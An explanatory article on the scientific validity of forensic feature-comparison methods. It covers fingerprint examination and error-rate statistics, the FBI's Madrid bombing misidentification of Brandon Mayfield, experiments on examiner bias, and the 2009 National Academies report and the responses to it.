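# Forensic science validity reviews and black-box error-rate studies

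## Comparing traces and measuring error

In forensic feature comparison, examiners decide whether two samples come from the same source by comparing their features. One sample usually comes from a crime scene and the other from a suspect or a suspect's belongings. The samples might be two fingerprints, two hairs, a shoeprint and a shoe, or a bullet from a victim and a test shot from a seized pistol. The examiners, many of whom work in police and government laboratories, then testify about the comparison as expert witnesses. Courts have accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century.

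For most of that century nobody properly measured how often examiners were wrong. A 1984 FBI handbook called fingerprinting "infallible", and examiners commonly testified that the method, correctly applied, always gave the right answer. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies objected to the lack of measurement. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, set out what adequate measurement would require. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) calls these procedures feature-comparison methods.

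### How an examiner compares two fingerprints

A latent print is the mark that ridged skin leaves by accident on a surface, mostly in sweat and oils. It is often invisible to the naked eye and usually smudged and incomplete. A known print, or exemplar, is one taken on purpose with ink or a scanner, for instance after an arrest. In *United States v. Baines*, a federal appeal over a thumbprint on a pistol magazine, Judge Holloway (2009) cited a study that put the average latent print at about 22 percent of a known print. If the police have a suspect, the examiner compares the latent print with that person's known prints. Otherwise, software searches a database for the most similar known prints, and the examiner compares those with the latent print.

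Examiners usually work in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). The fullest account is in *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), by the Expert Working Group on Human Factors in Latent Print Analysis, a panel sponsored by two US government agencies.

During analysis, the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. The coarsest detail is the pattern the ridges form, which is a loop, a whorl or an arch. Many people share each pattern, so it can rule a person out but not identify one. Finer detail comes from what examiners call minutiae, the points where individual ridges end or split in two. A very clear print may also show the edges of the ridges and the positions of the sweat pores.

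The examiner places the latent print beside the known print, picks a group of features in the latent print, and looks for the same group in the known one. A whorl in one print and an arch in the other can rule out a match in a split second. Most cases are less obvious because skin stretches and pressure varies, so two impressions of the same finger never agree perfectly. The examiner has to judge whether each difference comes from distortion or from the prints having been made by different fingers.

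In the evaluation stage, the examiner declares an identification (a match), an exclusion, or an inconclusive result, which means the evidence does not support either of the other answers firmly enough. Examiners have no common threshold for these decisions. Some look for a set number of agreeing minutiae, perhaps eight or twelve, while others use no number. Some exclude a print because of a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount differences if there are enough similarities.

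During verification, a second examiner looks at the prints. Some laboratories tell the second examiner what the first concluded, and others do not. Many verify only identifications, because checking everything would cost too much. In *Baines*, the examiner for the state of New Mexico could not tell whether the latent print came from a loop or a whorl, because the left side was missing. He found eleven points of agreement with the defendant's left thumb and gave his notes and marked-up copies to a colleague, who confirmed the match. He conceded in court that his colleague's confirmation was not an "independent identification".

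### Objective and subjective methods

PCAST divides feature-comparison methods according to how much they depend on human judgement. In an objective method, the rules for picking out features, comparing them and declaring a match are precise enough that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could follow them. Researchers can then test each step separately. Evidence of drunkenness became more objective in a similar way. Courts once had to rely on a police officer's impression of someone's behaviour and breath, until chemical tests replaced that impression with a measurement.

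Latent print comparison is a subjective method. The examiner chooses the features, weighs them and decides how much similarity is enough. Nobody can check these mental steps one at a time, so researchers check the examiners' answers. In a black-box study, they give many examiners many pairs of samples whose true origin the researchers know, and count the mistakes. PCAST accepts no other way of establishing the validity of a subjective method.

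A subjective judgment can be reliable. The Expert Working Group points out that most people, holding a heavy book in one hand and a much lighter one in the other, can correctly say which is heavier without an instrument. Comparing fingerprints may be as easy for a trained examiner, or it may be harder, and one has to test examiners to find out.

Without explicit rules, even a good study of fingerprint comparison can only measure the combined total of two kinds of mistake: false matches caused by coincidental similarity, and blunders such as swapped samples. A DNA analyst can calculate how often two people's profiles would agree by coincidence and treat blunders as a separate risk. "Error" in this statistical sense doesn't imply blame, since it includes cases where an examiner follows every step correctly and still matches prints from two different people.

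### Right answers, wrong answers and inconclusive ones

The ground truth of a test item is its correct answer. A mated pair is two samples from the same source, and a nonmated pair is two samples from different sources. If the examiner must choose between a match and an exclusion, there are four possible outcomes. Allowing inconclusive answers adds two more, one for each type of pair.

| Examiner's answer | Mated pair | Nonmated pair |
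|---|---|---|
| Match | True positive | False positive |
| Exclusion | False negative | True negative |
| Inconclusive | No decision | No decision |

Two rates summarise the table. The false positive rate is the share of nonmated pairs that examiners wrongly declare to match. Sensitivity is the share of mated pairs that they correctly declare to match. The Expert Working Group gives an invented example in which an examiner sees 100 pairs of each kind, never answers "inconclusive", and gets 99 of the nonmated pairs and 98 of the mated pairs right, for a false positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 98 percent. Both rates are needed because an examiner could achieve perfect sensitivity by declaring every pair a match, or avoid all false positives by excluding every pair.

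Inconclusive answers complicate the error rate, because researchers can include them in the denominator or leave them out. PCAST illustrates the difference with an extreme hypothetical case in which 1,000 tests of a method produce 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Dividing the errors by all the examinations gives an error rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. Dividing them by only the conclusive examinations gives 10 in 10, or 100 percent, because every conclusive answer was wrong.

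PCAST therefore wants juries to hear the false positive rate among conclusive examinations, since an examiner who reached no conclusion rarely gives evidence against anyone. The Expert Working Group takes the same view of the courtroom but notes that the police have a different interest. To an investigator, an examiner who shrugs at a perfectly usable print has failed, and a rate that leaves out the shrugs conceals the failure. Sensitivity is especially easy to flatter in this way. If examiners see 100 mated pairs and answer with 60 matches, 10 exclusions and 30 inconclusives, their sensitivity is 60 percent with the inconclusive answers in the denominator and 86 percent without them. (Whether an inconclusive answer can itself count as an error is a further dispute, which has been fiercest over firearms.)

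### Why casework cannot supply the rate

At the pretrial hearing in *Baines*, an FBI fingerprint specialist derived an error rate from the bureau's casework. He testified that the bureau had made "about one erroneous identification every 11 years" while making about a million identifications a year, which comes to one error in 11 million. He put the error rate of the method itself at zero, attributing all mistakes to individual practitioners. On cross-examination, he acknowledged that the FBI had no statistics from which to calculate its analysts' error rates.

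The figure counts only the errors that somebody discovered. In a real case, nobody knows for certain whether an identification is correct. A wrong one comes to light if, for example, the defence hires its own expert or other evidence later clears the person. Most defendants cannot afford an expert, many plead guilty before anyone contests the print, and a review after conviction is unlikely. The witness had assumed that every error had surfaced, which PCAST calls an obvious fallacy.

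The witness also divided by the number of identifications, so even a complete count of mistakes would have given only the share of declared matches that were wrong. Calculating a false positive rate requires the number of nonmated pairs that examiners compared, which he did not provide.

The appeals court recognised part of this problem. Holloway wrote that some erroneous identifications might never have come to light and that the true rate might be higher than the testimony suggested. He still called the known rate "impressively low" and held that it strongly supported the trial judge's decision to admit the evidence. But the defence had not challenged the figure, and the only question on appeal was whether the trial judge had abused her discretion. Jurors may already be inclined to believe such low numbers. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors guessed that a qualified examiner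 would wrongly match two people's fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

Counting errors requires samples of known origin, which verification records and case audits do not provide. When a verifier agrees with the first examiner, both may be wrong, and when they disagree, the record does not show which of them is right. Audits of old cases can reveal skipped steps and sloppy notes, but the auditors do not know the true source of the prints either.

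### What a run of correct answers proves

Tests with known answers are finite, and a short test can easily miss a rare error. Suppose that examiners make no false positives in n independent comparisons of nonmated pairs. The false positive rate in the study is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through all n comparisons without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to treat a value of p as reasonably compatible with the result so long as this chance is at least 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest such value:

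upper 95 percent confidence bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an examiner makes no false matches in n comparisons of nonmated pairs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the false-match rate is 26 percent for n = 10 and 3 percent for n = 100. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore compatible with an examiner who wrongly matches one nonmated pair in four. PCAST, which gives both examples, thinks a jury should hear the bound rather than just the observed error rate of zero. For larger n, 3/n approximates the bound well.

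If a study does contain errors, the bound is still the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer falls to 5 percent. Statisticians compute this bound in several ways, which give slightly different results. For zero errors in 100 tests, the four methods that PCAST lists give values between 1.9 and 3.2 percent.

The formula also shows how large a study must be to support a given false positive rate. PCAST holds that a reliable method's rate should certainly be below 5 percent. Examiners must complete 59 nonmated comparisons without a false positive to bring the bound under that level, and about 3,000 to bring it under 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in 11 million, they would need to complete roughly 33 million nonmated comparisons of known origin without a false positive.

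The Expert Working Group objects that the bound is very conservative. It argues that using the bound amounts to starting from the belief that an examiner's error probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, which is unrealistic for trained people. This is a reasonable objection to treating the bound as a best estimate, but a weaker one to using it as PCAST does, to tell a jury how high the rate might be. A more serious worry is that the bound may be too low, because the formula assumes independent tests. We learn much less about examiners in general from a hundred comparisons by one examiner, or of one easy print, than from a hundred varied ones.

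### How far a match should move us

Knowing both rates is not enough to calculate the probability that two matching prints came from the same finger, because that probability also depends on how likely a common source was before the comparison.

If a method has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and we assume for simplicity that examiners never answer "inconclusive", then a declared match is 0.90/0.02 = 45 times as probable for a mated pair as for a nonmated one. This number is the likelihood ratio, which PCAST calls the Bayes factor. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a pair is mated after a declared match equal the odds before the comparison multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

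If the other evidence makes a common source as likely as not, the prior odds are even, and a match raises them to 45 to 1, a probability of 45/46, or about 98 percent. If the prior odds are 100 to 1 against a common source, the same match raises them only to 45 to 100, a probability of 45/145, or about 31 percent. Among 10,100 pairs at those prior odds, 100 are mated and 10,000 are not. Examiners correctly match 90 of the mated pairs and wrongly match 200 of the others, so most of the declared matches are false even though the method's false positive rate is only 2 percent.

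The prior odds depend partly on how the police found the suspect. If the match came from searching 100,000 people's records, some statisticians would start from odds of 100,000 to 1 against a common source. A likelihood ratio of 45 would then raise the probability of a common source to only about 1 in 2,200. Other evidence can change the starting odds a great deal, and two jurors may reasonably start from different odds, so some commentators would give juries only the measured rates and leave the weighing to them.

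Even specialists confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a declared match is wrong. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes a 2011 fingerprint study with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a false negative rate of 7.5 percent, both with inconclusive answers in the denominator. It takes these figures to mean that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match, and nearly 8 times in every 100 that they declared an exclusion. But the 7.5 percent is the share of mated pairs that examiners wrongly excluded. By the Expert Working Group's tabulation of the same study, 450 of the examiners' 4,072 exclusions, or 11 percent, were wrong.

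## The Madrid fingerprint misidentification and examiner bias

On 11 March 2004, terrorists set off bombs on commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found two usable fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. Eight days later, the FBI attributed one of the prints to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who had nothing to do with the attack. He spent two weeks in jail.

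The real source of the print was found, which is unusual for a fingerprint error, so investigators could go through the examiners' work feature by feature and see where it went wrong. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General published its review in 2006.

### From the plastic bag to the arrest

The Spanish police sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven minutiae on the print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The software returned lists of up to 20 candidates. Mayfield's left index finger was fourth on the list from the criminal file, which held his prints because of a car burglary charge from his teens that was later dismissed. Green decided that the prints matched and, as was usual in his unit, stopped working through the list.

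John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match on 19 March. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, also looked at it and agreed, although the upper left part of the latent print matched nothing on Mayfield's finger and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but they didn't have time for a full comparison and didn't formally object.

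FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing connecting him to the bombing and no record that he had left the country. The FBI inferred from the lack of travel records that he might have travelled under a false name. When the Inspector General asked witnesses what evidence of false travel documents there had been, the fingerprint was the only evidence they could name that predated the first draft of this claim.

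On 13 April, the Spanish police laboratory reported that its own comparison was "negativo". The FBI laboratory stood by the match, and Wieners flew to Madrid to defend it. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but they had also noticed the discrepancy in the upper left part of the print, and they agreed only to re-examine the prints.

Reporters then began asking about an American suspect. Fearing that Mayfield would flee, the FBI arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charge. In the affidavit, an agent called the match a "100% identification" and wrote that the Spanish police were believed to have "felt satisfied" with it. Spanish officials later denied having agreed.

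The court appointed an independent examiner, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from a list of three. On 19 May he testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. His finger also matched the upper left part of the print. The judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

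### How Mayfield's print changed the reading of the latent one

The two men's fingerprints were similar. Green had charted 15 minutiae as matching Mayfield, and other FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify Daoud. Nobody knows exactly how rare such a resemblance is, but a database search is very good at finding it. The software returns the most similar prints in the database, so if the true source is missing, as Daoud was, every candidate is wrong and some may be confusingly close. In the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the 2006 review, one examiner recalled 25 to 30 erroneous identifications from his 14 years on a certification board, all but one of which had followed a computer search.

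The resemblance doesn't explain the other five points, which corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. None of them was among the seven minutiae Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. They lay in blurred or ambiguous areas of the latent print, where he apparently saw what Mayfield's print had led him to expect. The review calls this circular reasoning, because the examiner uses the known print to decide what is in the latent print and then counts the agreement as evidence that the prints match.

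Green's original seven points show the process most clearly, because the database search recorded them. He had coded four as ridge endings and three as splits. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed all three splits to endings, changed one ending to a split, and moved another ending down by one ridge. All five changes made the latent print look more like Mayfield's. Comparison with Daoud's print showed that Green had originally been right on four of the five.

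The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots between the ridges, none of which corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although the dots appeared in one of Mayfield's known prints but not in another impression of the same finger taken the same day.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Contextual bias occurs when information from outside the prints, such as a suspect's record or a colleague's opinion, influences an examiner's judgment. It can do harm even when that information is true. Suppose an examiner knows that a suspect has confessed and declares a doubtful print a match. The jury will treat the confession and the fingerprint as independent evidence, although the match partly depends on the confession.

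The examiners knew nothing about Mayfield's religion or clients when they declared the match, but they did by the time the Spanish laboratory disagreed. Wieners conceded that they might have rechecked the match with more scepticism if the suspect had been more ordinary. The Inspector General concluded that what they knew about Mayfield probably contributed to their failure to reconsider, but that the similarity of the prints and the FBI laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more.

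The cause of the failure in verification is less clear. Massey knew from the start that Green had declared a match, and several members of an international panel that the FBI convened after the error thought this had "tainted" his check. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that it had. Massey had left no notes and declined an interview, and Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to defer to, made the same mistake. But Moses also knew what the FBI had concluded. He later recalled that after he had found eight agreeing minutiae, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake is therefore evidence against deference to colleagues as the cause, but not against the influence of knowing their conclusion. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He also said that in about three years as unit chief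 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

### Experiments on bias

Dror, Charlton and Péron soon used the Madrid error in an experiment, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed months earlier to take a test at some unannounced time. For each expert, the researchers retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case about five years before. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

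A colleague then gave each expert the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a verdict. The experts could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again declared a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample. Four of the five changed their minds, which puts the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on the true proportion at about 34 percent, assuming the volunteers were typical examiners. The study also had no control group to show how often examiners change their minds without a misleading story.

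In a later study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications. If each of Dror's five experts had the same 11 percent chance of changing an identification, the chance that at least four would do so was about 1 in 1,500. The prints and time intervals differed between the studies, so this figure is only a rough guide, but ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation for the experts' changes. Most of the changed decisions in the retest were to "inconclusive", whereas three of Dror's experts changed to a non-match.

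The experiment provides less evidence of how often bias causes errors in ordinary casework. Telling the experts that the pair was a notorious mistake amounted to telling them the answer, and case files are rarely that explicit. This context also pushed the experts away from a match, so despite the paper's title, none of them made a false identification like the one in the Madrid case. Dror and colleagues acknowledged that they had used a strong context and called for subtler tests.

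Milder contexts have had smaller effects. In another experiment from 2006, six experts re-examined prints from their own past cases, sometimes with added information such as a confession. Across 48 trials they changed their minds about six pairs, a rate close to that in the retest. But the changes were most common when the decision was difficult or when they had received extra information. In a 2009 experiment on verification, outside information influenced both experts and novices, but novices more.

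Circular reasoning is easier to observe directly, because researchers can record what examiners mark before and after they see the known print. The FBI and the scientific nonprofit Noblis did this in a white-box study, which looks at how examiners reach their answers. In the study, 170 volunteers each examined 22 pairs of prints drawn from a pool of 320 (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016, *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*). *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014) describes the procedure. Examiners first saw only the latent print, marked its features and judged whether it was usable. If it was, they then saw the known print beside it and could revise their markings. The team reported in 2015 that examiners had changed their markings in over 90 percent of identifications.

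What Green did was therefore normal. A clear known print can draw attention to real details that the examiner overlooked in a smudged one, so revising the analysis doesn't make nine identifications in ten suspect. If the prints come from the same finger, most such revisions may well be improvements. But an examiner looking at a close non-match also finds more and more agreement, and cannot tell from that experience whether the prints come from the same finger.

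### Three remedies

One remedy is for examiners to document the latent print before they see the known one. They can still change their minds afterwards, but the record shows which features they saw before the comparison, and they can give less weight to any they added later. No FBI rule required this in 2004. Green told investigators that he routinely disregarded his original coding when he made a comparison, and the laboratory's written standards did not mention circular reasoning.

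*Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification*, another chapter of the 2006 review, recommends that examiners document the latent print before comparing it with candidate prints. It also raises a concern about the extra work, since many database searches lead nowhere, and suggests that examiners could first look quickly through the candidates. If one seemed promising, they would put its print aside and document the latent print before continuing. This saves work but makes the rule less effective, because the examiners have already seen the print that might bias them.

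Laboratories can also withhold from examiners any case facts that have no bearing on the comparison. Dror's five experts had explicit instructions to ignore the background, and four still changed their answers, so withholding such facts seems safer than relying on examiners' self-control. Somebody else then has to read the file and decide what to pass on. An examiner may need to know what surface a print was on and how the police developed it, since both affect distortion, but not the suspect's religion or whether the suspect has confessed.

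The third remedy is blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. Withholding that conclusion achieves little if laboratories send only matches for verification, because the verifier can guess it. FBI review teams therefore proposed one blind check per case report, with decoy prints mixed in and difficult non-matches in up to 10 percent of the packages. The Inspector General objected that verifiers would recognise the blind check and might be less careful with the rest of the case. The Inspector General instead proposed scattering non-matching decoys among all verifications. These decoys would have to be hard to exclude, and one of the Inspector General's consultants doubted that laboratories could find enough close non-matches.

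None of these procedures would have removed the ten points on which Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers really did resemble each other. A second examiner working blind could have been fooled by them too. (How far verification lowers error rates is a question for the later black-box studies.)

The forensic scientist Christophe Champod has objected that a focus on bias could crowd out work on objective methods. His objection has some merit, because fingerprint comparison is so open to circular reasoning precisely because it is subjective, and firmer rules would reduce the influence of expectation. But rules alone might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification. Many advocates of a numerical standard would require 12 agreeing points, and Green believed he had 15. As long as people pick out the features, a threshold can only be as reliable as their count. The FBI's review teams proposed research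 into a minimum threshold for identification alongside the changes to verification.

### From one error to an error rate

The Madrid case proved that experienced examiners could make a false match and then confirm it, but one known error cannot show how often this happens. The FBI re-examined all 16 prints that it had previously identified through database searches using only digital images. Different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, confirmed every match. The Inspector General found the exercise too narrow, since image quality had not caused the Madrid error. It was also too small. Even if the second examiners made no mistakes, finding no errors in 16 matches gives an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 17 percent on the error rate for such matches.

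The FBI's review teams had also called for rigorous, controlled tests of examiners' accuracy. According to the National Institute of Justice, a separate FBI committee on the scientific basis of fingerprint comparison found in 2006 that the method was more subjective than disciplines such as the chemical analysis of drugs. The committee recommended a black-box study that would test the examiners and their method together, and the FBI and Noblis published one in 2011.

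## The 2009 National Academies report

Between the FBI committee's recommendation in 2006 and the publication of its black-box study in 2011, the National Academies reviewed forensic science as a whole. The Academies are private societies of scientists, engineers and doctors that advise the US government. Their committee's findings are in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). (The Council is the body that carries out the Academies' studies.)

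### Who asked for the review

Anne-Marie Mazza, who directed the study, recalled in *The NRC (2009) Report Why, and What It Was Meant To Do* (2013) that a small group of leading forensic scientists had pressed the Academies for years to examine whether identification methods could withstand challenges in court. The Academies met resistance and found no agency or foundation willing to pay. Then a consortium of forensic organisations lobbied Congress, which authorised the study in November 2005.

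The Senate gave the committee eight tasks. Most concerned money, staff, new technology and the sharing of fingerprint databases, and none explicitly required it to assess whether the methods worked. The last task allowed the committee to examine any other issue it chose.

Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, who directed a statistics centre at Brown University, chaired the National Research Council's 17-member committee. The other members included the head of Virginia's state crime laboratory, two medical examiners, several lawyers and a chemist. The committee met eight times between January 2007 and November 2008, heard from examiners, researchers and lawyers, and read the published studies. It ran no experiments, and it decided early on that it could not feasibly evaluate every discipline in detail.

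Edwards had expected to find that forensic methods rested on solid science. "I was surprisingly mistaken," he told the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing in March 2009 (*The Need to Strengthen Forensic Science in the United States*, 2010).

### What DNA testing had exposed

DNA analysis entered forensic work in 1986 and gave investigators an independent check on older methods, because laboratories could test surviving biological samples from old cases. By November 2008 the Innocence Project, a legal organisation that uses DNA testing to free wrongly convicted people, had counted 223 exonerations in the United States.

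The number of these convictions that rested on bad forensic science is disputed. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2009, one speaker said that other forensic evidence had featured in more than half of 233 such cases and had probably contributed to the convictions. But accurate evidence can also feature in a wrongful conviction. For example, a hair may resemble the defendant's and still be someone else's. Some forensic scientists re-examined the Innocence Project's figures and rejected them, but accepted that faulty forensic science had sometimes helped to convict innocent people.

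Exonerations, like casework records, cannot provide an error rate, because they come only from cases in which biological evidence survived and somebody paid to test it.

A 2002 FBI study of hair comparison came closer to a measurement by testing the mitochondrial DNA of pairs of hairs that examiners had declared similar under the microscope. In 11 percent of these cases the DNA did not match. The test could also have missed some pairs from different people, because maternal relatives share mitochondrial DNA and unrelated people sometimes do. The 11 percent is a share of declared similarities, so it isn't a false positive rate. Nor were these cases necessarily errors, because most hair examiners claim only that a hair "could" have come from a particular person. However, several members of the National Academies committee had seen examiners in court use their own experience to attach probabilities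 to such resemblances.

### The central finding

The committee concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been "rigorously shown" to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

Nuclear DNA is found in the cell nucleus and, unlike mitochondrial DNA, is inherited from both parents. Analysts at the time compared it at 13 standard sites. Researchers had measured how much each site varies within different populations, so analysts could calculate the chance of a coincidental match. Laboratories had detailed written procedures, which scientists had tested before the method reached the courts. DNA analysts can still mislabel or contaminate a sample, and the committee did not claim their work was free of error.

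The finding applies only to claims that evidence came from a single source. Chemists who identify a seized powder as cocaine make no such claim, and the committee considered their methods sound. It also thought that microscopic hair comparison could help exclude suspects. A method may also work even if nobody has rigorously shown that it does. The committee noted that fingerprint analysis had more research and better protocols than bitemark analysis.

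Courts had admitted all these methods despite the lack of evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it was reliable. It suggested that they consider whether the method had been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate was, whether standards controlled its use, and whether the relevant scientists accepted it. Reported decisions indicated that judges in criminal trials rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts and that appeals courts seldom intervened. One exception was a 2007 death penalty trial in which Maryland state judge Susan Souder barred an examiner from attributing a fingerprint to the defendant. The committee didn't expect judges to solve the problem, since most have little scientific training and decide such questions alone and in a hurry.

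### Fingerprints, firearms and bitemarks

The committee thought it plausible that a careful examiner could tell whether two prints came from the same finger. But it objected that ACE-V, the four-step procedure examiners follow, is "not specific enough to qualify as a validated method". The procedure prescribes no measurements, does not guard against bias, and does not ensure that two examiners reach the same answer. Following its steps therefore does not show that the result is reliable.

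Some examiners, like the FBI's specialist in *Baines*, have claimed that the method itself has an error rate of zero. The committee called such claims scientifically implausible and refused to separate the method from the people who use it.

The report also rejected the common argument that fingerprint matches are reliable because every fingerprint is unique. Even if no two people have the same fingerprints, two fingers can leave smudged, partial prints that are hard to tell apart, and one finger leaves a different impression each time it touches something. Nobody had measured either kind of variation. Examiners sometimes cited an unpublished 1999 test in which Lockheed Martin compared 50,000 fingerprints with one another, but the committee found major flaws in its design and thought its conditions were far too favourable. Edwards told the Senate that when the committee asked a fingerprint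 specialist for the scientific basis for declaring a match from a partial or smudged print, the specialist conceded that the research had yet to be done.

Firearms examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Some marks, such as those showing the number of grooves in the barrel, are common to every gun of a model. Others supposedly belong to one gun alone, but a worn manufacturing tool can leave similar marks on a whole batch. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners allows its members to attribute a bullet to a particular gun if there is "sufficient agreement" between the marks. The agreement must exceed the best known agreement between marks from different tools and be consistent with the agreement between marks from the same tool.

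The association doesn't say how to measure either condition, so examiners have to rely on what they remember seeing. An examiner who has never seen a very close non-match may require too little similarity to declare a match. The committee looked at summaries of 68 studies of firearms and toolmarks and found that the studies relied heavily on examiners' subjective findings. It concluded that there was too little research to establish how reliable and repeatable the methods were.

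The committee judged bitemark analysis more harshly. Identifying a biter from a mark on skin requires that people's teeth differ enough, that skin records the differences, and that the record survives swelling and healing. The committee found that nobody had established the first two, and that healing and the elasticity of skin distort the marks. It received no evidence of a scientific basis for identifying one person to the exclusion of all others. It also cited controlled comparisons in which experts had disagreed widely and produced a high percentage of false positives. The committee still thought it reasonable to assume that bitemarks could sometimes rule out a suspect.

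### The recommendations

The committee made 13 recommendations and tied most of them to the first, that Congress create a National Institute of Forensic Science. This independent federal agency would fund research, set standards, and establish rules for accrediting laboratories and certifying examiners.

The committee had considered giving the job to an existing agency. The National Science Foundation had experience running research programmes but few ties to crime laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had only a modest forensic programme. The committee ruled out the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, because its main task is to enforce the law, whereas forensic science must serve both defendants and prosecutors.

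The proposed institute would pay for studies of accuracy that used realistic case material and a representative sample of examiners and laboratories. The studies would also measure how accuracy changes with the condition of the evidence. The committee wanted researchers to distinguish a profession's average performance from that of a particular examiner or laboratory. A jury hears from one examiner, who may be much better or worse than average.

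The committee separately recommended research on human bias, including whether examiners' results change when they know about a suspect's background or the investigators' theory of the case. It cited the experiments by Dror and colleagues as evidence that examiners are vulnerable to bias, but said it could not assess the full size of the problem.

The committee also wanted standard terms for reports and testimony. Examiners used phrases such as "match", "consistent with" and "cannot be excluded as the source of" without any agreed meaning. Among fingerprint examiners, "negative" could mean that they had excluded the suspect, reached no conclusion, or searched and found nothing. The committee wanted model reports to specify what an examiner had to disclose, and said that all reports should describe the uncertainty of the result.

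Finally, the committee wanted public laboratories to leave the administrative control of police forces and prosecutors' offices. Congress has little direct power over state and local laboratories, so the committee proposed offering them money to make the change.

### The replies

Edwards was the only witness at the Senate hearing on 18 March 2009, but several organisations submitted written statements. One was the International Association for Identification, which represents fingerprint examiners and other forensic specialists. According to *A Path Forward* (2012), an article in the defence lawyers' magazine *The Champion*, the association answered the criticism of ACE-V by saying there was "no research to suggest" that properly trained examiners could not reliably identify people from whole or partial prints.

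This is a weak defence of fingerprinting, because one could say the same of any untested method. The prosecution asks a jury to rely on the examiner, so it should have to show that examiners are reliable. But the association was right that the committee had no measurements showing that examiners were unreliable.

The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA), which represents prosecutors, also sent a letter. Its president wrote in an NDAA column in early 2009 that the Innocence Project had made "grossly exaggerated claims" about the role of faulty forensic science in its exonerations. Later that year, the NDAA told its members that many of the recommendations had merit, but that the Academies had interpreted their instructions from Congress in a way Congress had not intended. The Senate's list of tasks lends some support to this complaint, since it was mostly about resources. But the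 Senate explicitly allowed the committee to add topics, and recommending more money for these methods without asking whether they worked would have been odd.

Peter Neufeld, co-director of the Innocence Project, submitted a statement in March and testified at a second Senate hearing in September. He said in *Testimony of Peter Neufeld* (2009) that the organisation also worked to reform the justice system to prevent further miscarriages of justice. According to *Bringing standards to an important scientific discipline* (Fiano, 2009), Neufeld contrasted forensic science with medicine and DNA typing. Barry Matson, a prosecutor, told the same hearing that the severe criticism was unjustified.

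The committee could establish a good deal without running its own experiments. It had asked the forensic professions for their evidence, and they had strong reasons to provide it, so the gaps it found were very probably real. A single proven mistake, such as the Mayfield identification, refutes a claim of infallibility. The written procedures also plainly leave the crucial decisions to the examiner.

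Vague rules do not prove that examiners get the answers wrong. The committee did not know whether fingerprint examiners wrongly matched one nonmated pair in ten or one in ten thousand. It placed fingerprints above bitemarks largely because they had been studied more, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. A defence lawyer could fairly cite the report to argue that nobody had measured the error rate, but not that the rate was high.

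### What the government built

In September 2009 the board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences voted unanimously to support the recommendations, as announced in its *Response to the National Academy of Sciences' "Forensic Needs" Report* (2009). Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a reform bill in January 2011 and his committee was still holding hearings on the subject in July 2012, but Congress never created the independent institute.

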